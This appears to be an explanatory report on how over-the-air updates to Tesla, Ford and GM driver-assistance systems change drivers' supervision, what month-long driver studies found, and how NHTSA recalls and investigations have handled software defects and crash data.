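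Tesla can still set its own cap on how far the system may exceed the speed limit. In November 2026, while Tesla was seeking approval in the European Union, an update lowered that cap from 50% to 10% above the limit, according to *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回* (2026), a short item on the Chinese news site Sina.

### The dispute over attention warnings

Around the end of 2022, a Twitter user suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on FSD shouldn't get reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, according to Bishop's *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (2023).

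A mileage total measures how much someone has used the system, not how closely they watched it, and Musk said in 2016 that long use led drivers to ignore the warnings. Still, experienced drivers may well know better than beginners where the software fails, and reminders can irritate people who are already paying attention.

In 2023, a hidden setting became public that let Autopilot run for long periods without asking the driver to apply force to the wheel. According to Fung's *Washington investigates Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ autopilot*, people nicknamed it "Elon mode". Tesla had not told owners about it.

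NHTSA responded on 26 July 2023 with a special order, which requires a company to answer questions under oath. Donaldson (2023), the agency's acting chief counsel, wrote in the covering letter that more drivers might try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it. He warned that relaxing the controls could lead to "greater driver inattention" and poorer supervision of Autopilot.

The order contained ten requests. NHTSA asked when Tesla had added the setting to its engineering cars and to customers' cars, how many cars had it, and in how many of those someone had switched it on. It also asked how to activate and reverse the setting, and how the setting changed the warnings. Tesla had to explain why it had put the setting in customers' cars, describe any plans to enable it there within a year, and hand over reports of crashes and near misses.

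The agency gave Tesla until 25 August to reply and threatened fines of up to $26,315 a day. It published the letter on 29 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023).

The regulator's questions distinguish between installing a function and switching it on, which an owner would find hard to tell apart. An update can do the first without the second, so a car may contain a different division of work that its driver has never seen. The letter shows that even the regulator had to ask the manufacturer which arrangements were present in cars on the road. It doesn't establish how many customers used the setting or whether any crashed while using it.

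NHTSA says it closed its Autopilot investigation after Tesla recalled the cars for insufficient controls against misuse. The pressure to reduce reminders continued. In 2024, with version 12.4 of FSD, Tesla made the cabin camera the main check on attention, so drivers no longer had to keep nudging the wheel if the camera could see their eyes. They could keep both hands off the wheel for longer but had less freedom to look away.

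Tesla North's *Tesla Software Update 2025.32.8.5 Release Notes* (2025) relayed a promise that version 14 would "nag you much less" once Tesla had verified its safety across all its cars. At the company's annual meeting in November 2025, Musk said Tesla expected to let drivers text within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics. In December, he wrote that the latest version already allowed texting, depending on the surrounding traffic.

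If the car's software allows phone use, the driver gets fewer warnings, but the driver's duties stay the same. Most American states ban texting at the wheel, and Tesla can't change that with an update. Tesla's own instructions also remain stricter than Musk's remarks. In November 2026, Musk promoted FSD as a way for older people to travel more safely, and a Tesla advertisement featured a 93-year-old. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the fine print still required the driver to watch the road. She points out that the drivers who most need such help may be the least able to supervise it.

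### The end of Autopilot

Tesla included Autopilot in every new car from April 2019. In January 2026, it stopped including automatic steering, and by September it no longer offered Autopilot to new customers.

This sales decision took away a middle option for new customers, though cars that already had Autopilot kept it. With basic Autopilot, the driver set the speed and decided when to change lanes, while the software kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. New customers who want the car to steer must now subscribe to FSD, which also sets the speed and selects the lane. Those who prefer to make those decisions themselves can still use cruise control, but they must do all the steering.

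### Updates at Ford and General Motors

Other manufacturers have moved some of the same decisions. In 2022, Ford announced version 1.2 of its hands-free system, BlueCruise, which could change lanes when the driver tapped the indicator and suggest a lane change behind slow traffic. It could also slow down for sharp bends and move slightly to one side of the lane beside a large vehicle. Ford introduced these functions on new Mustang Mach-E cars and planned to send them to existing ones later. With version 1.5, on the 2025 Mach-E, the car can start a lane change by itself.

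General Motors made similar changes to Super Cruise. In the first version, drivers had to steer through lane changes themselves. Later cars changed lanes when the driver used the indicator, and from the 2022 model year some could start lane changes on their own. At Ford, GM and Tesla, the driver first ordered or approved a lane change and later only had to supervise it. But Ford and GM introduced the last step on new models, so buyers could find out about it before they chose the car, while Tesla added it to cars that people already owned.

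The manufacturers differ more over where drivers may use the software. Super Cruise and BlueCruise allow hands-free driving only on roads that the manufacturer has mapped and approved. In August 2022, GM announced that it would double the Super Cruise network to about 400,000 miles, mostly through over-the-air updates, and include some undivided highways for the first time. Drivers could then let go of the wheel on roads where the software had not previously allowed it. But GM still decided which roads were suitable, whereas Tesla left that decision to its drivers in 2016.

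Ford's and GM's changes mostly gave the software more to do. Both companies may also have tightened their systems, but Tesla's reversals are easier to trace because sites such as Tessie keep its release notes for each version. GM's plan to let drivers look away would go further than any of these changes because it would give the car the job of watching the road. None of the Tesla updates in the table has done that.

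## What do months of use and new versions do to a driver's judgement?

To supervise the software, a driver has to know where it tends to fail. Drivers learn most of this by using the software, and an update can make some of what they learned out of date. The effects of use are easier to see while the software stays the same.

### A month with the same software

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for four weeks at a time and filmed them driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 people from the Boston area who drove in two 2017 Volvo S90s. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both,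 so each driver used only one version.

Analysts measured how much of their motorway driving time people spent on distracting activities such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
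| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The later figures for groups A and B come from very little driving with Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, group A used it for only about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's overall increase was statistically significant, but group A's was not. Drivers also used the automation less in the second half of the month. Reagan and colleagues think that some cautious drivers had stopped using it, which would mean that most of the later data came from more trusting drivers.

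Hands-off driving shows a similar problem. Group A's time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2% with Pilot Assist, while group B almost never let go. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month. Reagan and colleagues reanalysed that group and found that the odds had risen about 9.5-fold, with a plausible range from 3 to 33. The increase is fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain.

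Reagan and colleagues describe a study in which McDonnell and others tested drivers before and after six weeks with partial automation. The mental workload of using it fell only on a simple motorway.

### Learning the limits and learning the monitor

Learning the system's limits helps a driver supervise it, for example by taking over before a junction that it handles badly. Drivers can also learn how the monitoring works and when to nudge the wheel to stop a warning, but this doesn't help them supervise the system.

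In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) observed the second kind. They followed 14 people for a month in 2020 Tesla Model 3s. Twelve were men, and none had experience of partial automation. Autopilot still monitored drivers only by the force they applied to the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 reminders over the 12,161 miles driven with the system on.

From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers let the first reminder appear more often but rarely waited for the next warning.

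In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of warnings began, so many of the reminders were probably unnecessary. By the fourth week, this had fallen to 43%. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel still took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but they let go again about a second sooner after the warning stopped than they had before. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around each initial warning.

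Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the warnings, so they can't say how attentive drivers were for the rest of each trip. During the month, the drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car while learning about Autopilot. Still, they had clearly learned how much inattention the monitor would allow.

Drivers do learn some of the real limits. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of FSD. Users described switching the system off before bad weather, unusual roads or situations they expected it to handle poorly. Some also avoided using it on roads they didn't know. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) reports an earlier four-week trial in which drivers mostly used such systems on suitable roads, though some may have used them elsewhere.

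Drivers find the car's less visible behaviour harder to learn, as the IIHS owner survey suggested for cooperative steering. A driver notices when the car brakes for no reason, but may never notice the rule for when lane centring switches off.

### Calibrated trust and rare failures

A driver's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. A driver can reasonably trust the software on an empty motorway and distrust it at roadworks. Drivers who trust the system too much become inattentive, while those who trust it too little give up useful help.

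*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) treats the driver's mental model as a way of predicting what the car will do. The driver compares the prediction with what happens and corrects the model if the two differ, so a failure that hasn't happened yet doesn't prompt a correction.

Suppose someone drives 300 kilometres a week with the software on. If it fails on average once every 100 kilometres, the driver has a 95% chance of seeing a failure in the first week. If it fails once every 20,000 kilometres, the average wait for a failure is 15 months, and the driver has a 46% chance of seeing none in the first year. By the time the first failure comes, the driver may have stopped expecting one, and that failure may cause a crash.

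A long run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one overtake out of 200, a driver has a 61% chance of seeing 100 clean overtakes in a row. At one mistake in 20,000, the chance is 99.5%. After 100 clean overtakes, the driver can't easily tell which of the two systems they have.

It doesn't follow that better software is more dangerous. What matters is how many failures the driver misses:

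missed failures = number of failures × share that the driver misses

Over 20,000 kilometres, the less reliable system fails 200 times. If its wary driver misses one failure in 1,000, the expected number of missed failures is 0.2. The more reliable system fails once, so its driver would have to miss one failure in five to match that number. If the driver misses a smaller share, the more reliable system is safer, even though its driver is much less prepared.

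One in five could be right for a driver who has looked away, but the month-long studies can't establish the real figure because they recorded distraction and not how well people handled failures. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and others in which drivers took up other activities and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for one.

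Loss of driving skill could make this worse, but these studies offer little support for the idea. They didn't test how well people steered or braked by hand after a month of automation. Groups A and C became more distracted while driving unassisted, but perhaps only because they had grown comfortable in a borrowed car. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills was based mainly on industrial plants, where operators might go much longer without practice.

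### When an update makes the driver wrong

An update can make a driver's mental model wrong in either direction. Two earlier examples show how.

| What the driver has learned | What the update changes | What the driver keeps doing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car handles short slip roads badly | It now handles them well | Takes over before each one | The driver never sees the improvement |
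| The car waits for a six-second gap before overtaking | It now accepts four seconds | Seldom checks the mirror | The driver finds out when the car pulls out |

The first mistake is mostly harmless, but it can last for years because a driver who always takes over gets no evidence that the software has improved. The second corrects itself when a trusting driver encounters the new weakness, but that may take a near miss.

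Frequent updates also leave drivers little time to learn each version. In summer 2026, older Teslas received three versions of FSD v14 Lite in about seven weeks. A driver who drove 300 kilometres a week and installed each version promptly would have covered roughly 1,000 kilometres before the next arrived. Over that distance, the chance of meeting a failure that happens once every 20,000 kilometres is about 5%. Experience with the old version still applies where the new one drives the same way, but the driver can't tell where that is.

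### The evidence on updates

There is little direct evidence about how updates affect drivers. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley recorded six months of her own driving in a Tesla Model S. Automation let her pay more attention to traffic and signs, but her attention also lapsed, she got confused about which mode the car was in, and the car changed mode unexpectedly. Her trust in the car grew over the months. However, she was only one driver, and an unusually well-informed one, and her growing trust may not have matched the car's actual reliability.

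Some of the drivers whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed used a new release for short periods to find its limits, and others temporarily stopped using one because of bugs. Interviewees also described sudden, needless braking, which led some to stop using the system for a while. The researchers associate this braking with Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone. If the switch did cause it, Tesla introduced a weakness that experienced drivers then had to discover.

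Testing a new version cautiously is sensible, but these people were not typical drivers. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. In a University of Waterloo study of Tesla drivers, Dikmen likewise found that most consulted several sources of information after an update, and described them as early adopters. Many other Tesla owners probably treat an update more like a phone update.

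The Volvo trial is closer to an experiment. After the first update, the steering stayed on through some curves, tunnels and exits where it had previously dropped out. The second update made the hands-on warnings more urgent. Group C, which had both changes, was the most distracted. This could mean that better steering encouraged inattention or that the new warnings didn't work.

But group C differed in other ways. The researchers had changed the recruitment rules to find people who drove a lot on motorways, and the group used Pilot Assist far more than the other groups did. Its training also emphasised the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. Reagan told IIHS that the team "couldn't say for sure" whether the software explained the differences.

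Even without those complications, the trial couldn't show how drivers respond to an update, because each group met its version as a new system and had no old one to unlearn. The Tesla study came closer by accident, since its cars ran 12 software versions during the project, but Mueller and colleagues did not examine their effects. The study appeared in a journal in May 2025, but the software dates from 2021 and 2022.

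Researchers could isolate the effect of an update by letting people drive one version for several months, updating half the cars, and then comparing where drivers in both groups look and when they take over. The update should make the car worse in some way, with that change staged safely in a simulator or on a test track, because the main danger is a surprise after a long period without one.

### Differences between cars of the same model

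Even without an update, what a driver learns in one car may not apply to another. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), Bauchwitz and Cummings rented three Model 3s from 2018 and ran the same tests on each, on a motorway and a closed track.

In a mock construction site, painted lines moved the lane to one side and cones blocked the old lane. Two cars steered clear of the cones in all ten runs. The third headed for them every time and warned the driver in only three of its ten runs. In another test, the driver let each car drift towards the edge of the road with cruise control on. The cars were set to warn the driver and steer back, but in half of the 28 usable runs they did neither.

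The same car could also behave very differently from one run to the next, so a driver who had seen only one run would have had a poor idea of what to expect. On a stretch where the lane markings ended before two sharp bends, the third car first prompted the driver to take over within 53 metres of the start of the bend in five runs. In the other five, it drove about 380 metres before doing so. All three cars stopped safely in every run of this test, even though the driver ignored the warnings.

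The third car had received new software the evening before testing began, but the update may not explain its behaviour. The car also had a newer computer than the other two, and its owner had noticed similar trouble with earlier software versions, usually in the first hour or two after fast charging. Software versions differed between the cars and changed during the tests. The study shows that cars sold as the same model can differ greatly, but three cars are too few to show why. Whatever the cause, someone who borrows a partner's Tesla or gets a replacement while their own is in the workshop may encounter these differences.

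### Which remedies might work

Release notes are the easiest remedy, but they only work if they describe the change and drivers read them. Volvo's dealer gave the research team paperwork that confirmed the first update but included little about what it did. One of the researchers noticed the change in steering on a test drive. An ordinary owner would also have had to notice it while driving, without knowing what to look for. Dikmen found that Tesla drivers looked for information online instead of using the owner's manual, so what they learn about an update may depend on other owners.

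Training can explain more than a page of notes can. The volunteers in both month-long studies had about 90 minutes of individual instruction, including a drive on the road, which is probably more than most buyers get. Many still became more distracted or learned to work around the reminders. Neither study had an untrained group, so drivers may have done worse without the training. But it evidently didn't keep people attentive for a month, and a quiz on the same material probably wouldn't either. A quiz could at least confirm that a driver knows about a changed overtaking rule before the car starts using it.

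In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) work towards minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. Any training course would need a follow-up whenever an update changed something it had taught.

Manufacturers can also introduce functions gradually, for instance by letting new drivers use the system only on simple roads for the first two weeks. That would limit the harm from early misunderstandings. But groups A and B in the Volvo trial were most careful in those two weeks, so the restrictions would end just as drivers became less attentive. Bringing some restrictions back after a major update may make more sense, because experienced drivers are likely to be overconfident then.

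Another option is to show drivers how a new version behaves before they rely on it. *AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype in a driving simulator, in which a stand-in model shows what the new software would do without controlling the car. Its pilot study suggests that this helps people understand the software's driving style and predict when it will act. A car could do something similar on the owner's commute, pointing out where the new version would have pulled out and the old one would have waited. The owner would still have to pay attention to the preview, and *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) warns that people are unlikely to spend enough time studying examples of a system's behaviour. A preview also can't show a rare failure that the manufacturer hasn't found.

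Warnings are the remedy with the best evidence of changing drivers' behaviour over time. In the Tesla study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting the warnings to each driver, so that someone who keeps triggering reminders gets the next one sooner and sees it escalate faster. This would make it harder for drivers to learn a fixed interval and exploit it. After an update, a manufacturer could also shorten the intervals for everyone until drivers have had some time with the new version, but this still needs testing.

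## Can a remote recall repair the way driver and software work together?

Earlier warnings, longer lockouts and stricter attention checks are all software changes, so a manufacturer can send them to its connected cars within weeks. If the manufacturer does this to correct a safety defect, US law treats the update as a recall.

### How US law treats a software defect

No American authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. On 3 September 2026, for example, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a self-certified driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

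The federal standards don't specify how a Level 2 system must share the driving with a person, so NHTSA deals with these systems mainly through the law on defects. A car can meet every standard and still have a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A manufacturer that discovers a defect must report it, notify the owners and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to one first.

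An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation of how common and serious the problem is. NHTSA can then upgrade it to an engineering analysis. According to Fortune (2022), this is the final stage, and in most cases it leads to a recall or the end of the inquiry within a year.

The same update can be a recall remedy or an ordinary improvement, depending on whether the manufacturer declares a defect. In a recall, the manufacturer publicly describes the fault, notifies owners and reports quarterly on how many cars have the repair, while an ordinary update comes with release notes.

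NHTSA sometimes ends an inquiry after a series of updates. In April 2026 it closed one into nearly 2.6 million Teslas whose owners could move them around car parks with a phone app. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports roughly 100 crashes, none with injuries. Tesla had sent out six updates, and the last added a separate neural network for detecting objects. According to Electrek, NHTSA cited the low number and severity of the incidents, and stressed that closing the inquiry did not mean the cars had no defect.

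### The first recalls of driving behaviour

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars with the test version of FSD because the software could let them roll through some junctions with stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla had deliberately programmed the cars to do this when the software detected no other traffic or pedestrians nearby. It disabled the function with a remote update. The defect was especially easy to repair this way because it was a single behaviour that programmers could switch off.

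The recall of February 2023 covered 362,758 cars running the same test software and addressed a wider set of faults. The cars could go straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without stopping fully at a stop sign, or drive through a yellow light without enough caution. They could also respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla promised an update to improve these behaviours. Musk objected to calling an over-the-air update a recall, but the word describes the manufacturer's legal duties, which are the same whether the repair is made in a workshop or over the air.

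One of these faults has been reported again. By October 2025, NHTSA had four crash reports, six complaints and one media report about Teslas on FSD that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Tesla had switched to an end-to-end network since the 2023 remedy, so these reports don't prove that the remedy failed, but they do mean that a repair to one version may not last into the next. Unlike a new brake hose, repaired software may be retrained or replaced by the manufacturer a few months later.

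### The recall over driver engagement

The December 2023 recall concerned the driver's part in shared control. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the investigation behind it, which combined crash analysis, tests of the cars and research on how people used them. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, including at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

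Autopilot was easy to switch on and had a lot of authority over steering, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its safeguards did too little to keep them attentive. NHTSA called this a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority" and found it in all Tesla models and hardware versions. Tesla could have reduced the mismatch by strengthening the safeguards, giving the software less authority, or allowing Autopilot on fewer roads.

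Tesla chose the safeguards. It filed a recall for 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, after meetings that began on 16 October. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not know which functions are on | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; an accidental steering override then cancels both steering and speed control |
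| Drivers can use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic lights and signs there |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers may stop supervising later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

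The single-pull option addresses the risk that a driver takes over part of the control without noticing. With the older double-pull setting, a driver who nudges the wheel by accident can cancel Autopilot's steering while its cruise control keeps the car at 120 km/h. If the driver doesn't notice, they still believe the software is steering. With a single pull, the nudge cancels both steering and cruise control, and the car slows down enough for the driver to feel it.

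But the option was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and could switch it off again just as easily. NHTSA's testers changed it while driving. Drivers unaware of the problem most needed this protection and had the least reason to look for the setting.

The update reached most cars quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla counted 1,821,966 cars as remedied for the first quarter of 2024, or 90% of the total. By the end of 2025 the count was 2,007,492, or 99%. These figures don't show how many drivers turned on the single-pull option.

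### Did the recall work?

NHTSA began to doubt the remedy within months. On 25 April 2024 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites preliminary tests and crashes involving repaired cars as reasons.

There were 20 such crashes, and they fell into the same three groups that NHTSA had identified before the recall. In nine, the front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. In six, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering while cruise control stayed on.

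NHTSA also compared cars with and without the remedy at its test centre. It found no difference in when the warnings began when the cabin camera was covered. The test was narrow because it didn't cover cars whose camera can see the driver, but some older Teslas have no cabin camera.

Tesla had meanwhile changed part of the remedy, adjusting the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after activation and the length of time it sampled. It had also released updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall didn't include these updates. If they corrected safety defects, Tesla should have declared them.

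The 20 crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every accident of the kind it addressed. Judging whether such accidents became rarer also requires knowing how far the cars were driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. The agency has published no conclusion, and the inquiry appears to still be open more than two and a half years after it began.

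Other companies' software fixes have raised similar doubts. In November 2026, CBT News reported that 2,895 of Waymo's driverless taxis were under a recall query because most of their illegal encounters with school buses had happened after the company's fix.

### The open investigations

NHTSA has two large investigations of FSD under way. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| | Traffic violations | Low visibility |
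|---|---|---|
| Opened | 7 October 2025 | 17 October 2024 |
| Cars | 2,882,566 | 3,203,754 |
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis, since 18 March 2026 |
| Changes so far | Tesla acted on one junction in Maryland | Tesla updated the detection of poor visibility |
| Recall | None announced | None announced |

The first began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In most, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Electrek (2026) reported that the count of violations had reached 80 by December 2025.

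NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law at Level 2, but it is also asking whether the software's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". In some cases, the car stopped at a red light and then set off while the light was still red. A driver who has seen the car stop correctly has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it moves 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three, which is probably far enough to be in the path of crossing traffic.

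Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. One strength of remote updates is that the company could deal with a known trouble spot without seeing any of the cars. But the inquiry covers the whole country, and a correction at one junction may not help at others. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April 2026 to finish its answers about individual incidents.

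The low-visibility investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone and is supposed to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier.

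Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla why a 2024 update weakened the warning about degraded vision by turning it from red to yellow and removing its chime. It also asks whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond, how much Tesla expected each relevant update to reduce crashes, how much each one did, and whether Tesla intends to file a recall. NHTSA extended the deadline for the most demanding answers to 23 September.

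NHTSA is also investigating companies other than Tesla. It began an engineering analysis of Ford's BlueCruise in January 2025, after fatal crashes into stationary cars at night, and opened an inquiry into comma.ai's openpilot in September 2026.

### Crash reports without mileage

Much of NHTSA's evidence comes from a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 120 km/h a car travels a kilometre in that time, so a report doesn't establish that the software was still driving at impact, let alone that it caused the crash. The length of the window also affects how many crashes are counted. NHTSA used 15 seconds in its low-visibility letter, and Tesla has used five for its own safety statistics.

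The reports give the number of crashes but not the distance driven without one. A manufacturer with many connected cars will also learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. When NHTSA published its first figures in 2022, Tesla had reported the most crashes, but The Autopian pointed out that little could be concluded from that. Some companies may also have put their systems in the wrong category.

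Crash reports can be late or incomplete. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit into delayed reports from Tesla, which blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed. In the low-visibility investigation, Tesla described data-labelling problems that NHTSA thought could have caused the company to miss some crashes. A fall in reported crashes after an update could therefore come from safer driving or from worse reporting.

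Outsiders have even less information about crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged but redacted data. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases from federal records, also with redactions. Outsiders can't connect a crash with an update unless they know which software version the car was running.

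### The 40 percent claim

The best-known attempt to measure an update's effect shows how much missing data can affect the result. In 2017 NHTSA used Tesla's mileage and airbag data for about 44,000 cars and reported that airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed automatic steering.

Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, obtained the data through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published a reanalysis in 2019. The data lacked an exact mileage at installation for more than half of the cars. NHTSA had counted crashes before the update but not all the miles the cars had driven by then, so its crash rate for that period was too high.

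Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and have 10 crashes in total. The true rate is one crash per million miles. If half the cars have no recorded mileage but the calculation still includes all 10 crashes, the rate appears to be two per million. If the true rate after the update is still one per million, the update will seem to have halved the crash rate even though it had no effect.

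The consultancy then looked only at the 5,714 cars with complete data.

| | Airbag deployments | Miles driven | Deployments per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automatic steering | 32 | 42.0 million | 0.76 |
| After automatic steering | 64 | 52.8 million | 1.21 |

In these cars, the rate rose by 59%. But there were so few crashes that chance alone could have produced much of the increase. By a standard calculation, the plausible range is 4% to about 140%. The 5,714 cars were also only about an eighth of the total, and cars with complete records may have differed from the rest in age or use.

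Both figures compare periods before and after the installation of automatic steering and include miles driven with it off, so they don't measure its effect when a driver uses it. Tesla also sent other updates during the same period, and owners were getting used to their cars. The reanalysis is a good reason to discard the 40% claim, but weak evidence that automatic steering made the cars more dangerous.

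### The manufacturers' own safety rates

Since 2018, Tesla has published the average miles driven per crash for Teslas with driver assistance on, Teslas with it off, and all American cars. The figure with driver assistance on has usually been much the highest, but people use these systems more on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

Suppose there is one crash for every two million miles on motorways and one for every half a million in cities, whether the software is on or not. The rates are then 0.5 and 2 per million miles. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, the assisted rate is

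0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 crashes per million miles

If they do only 30% of their unassisted miles there, the unassisted rate is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 crashes per million miles

Assisted driving appears to be 58% safer, even though the software makes no difference on motorways or in cities. To correct this, analysts can compare assisted and unassisted driving separately on each type of road, then combine the results using the same mix of motorway and city miles for both.

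The driver's age can distort a comparison with the national average in a similar way. If drivers under 25 crash three times as often as others, and drive 10% of all miles but only 2% of the miles in one make of car, that make will have a crash rate about 13% below average even if its software has no effect. The car's age can also distort the comparison, because newer cars tend to have better brakes and automatic emergency braking.

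When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, corrected Tesla's early figures for road type and driver age, Autopilot's apparent advantage largely disappeared. The weakness of these corrections is that outsiders have to estimate where Tesla's customers drive and how old they are. Tesla could replace many of these estimates with data from its cars. NHTSA has asked it for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help, though mileage by road type would help more.

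A manufacturer could also test an update properly by choosing at random which cars get it first. If cars with the old software have one airbag crash per million assisted miles, researchers would need about 350 crashes among those cars to have a good chance of detecting a 20% lower rate in the updated cars. With a million cars in each group and 10 assisted miles per car per day, that would take about five weeks. Detecting the same improvement in deaths, at an invented rate of one per 100 million assisted miles, would take nearly ten years.

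Manufacturers often lack good evidence that a recall over driver engagement will work. When they do have it, delaying a safety repair for a million owners is hard to defend. Tesla's staged releases already make some owners wait, but the company doesn't choose those owners at random.

### What a remote recall can repair

The case for remote recalls is strongest when engineers know which behaviour is wrong. Owners don't have to book an appointment, and almost every car gets the repair. Software can sometimes protect physical parts too. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail, and used an update to reduce the electrical and mechanical stress on a circuit board. With a workshop recall, many of those cars would have stayed on the road with the fault for months. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026.

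A remote update can reach every car quickly and still fail to keep drivers engaged, because its effect depends on how drivers respond, and they adapt to warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether it tested parts of the 2023 remedy with human participants.

An update can't add a sensor. If cameras alone can't see far enough in glare or fog, better software may recover some of the missing information, but a poor image limits how much. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title doesn't prove that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. If the investigation finds that the cars need radar, workshops would have to install it, which would be very expensive.

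A software update can narrow a system's operational design domain without new parts. Tesla could have responded to the 2023 finding by restricting automatic steering to motorways, much as GM and Ford restrict hands-free driving to roads they have mapped. Instead, it made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and signs, so drivers could still use Autopilot in places it wasn't designed for. Under US law the manufacturer proposes the remedy, and a restriction would have taken away something customers had paid for.

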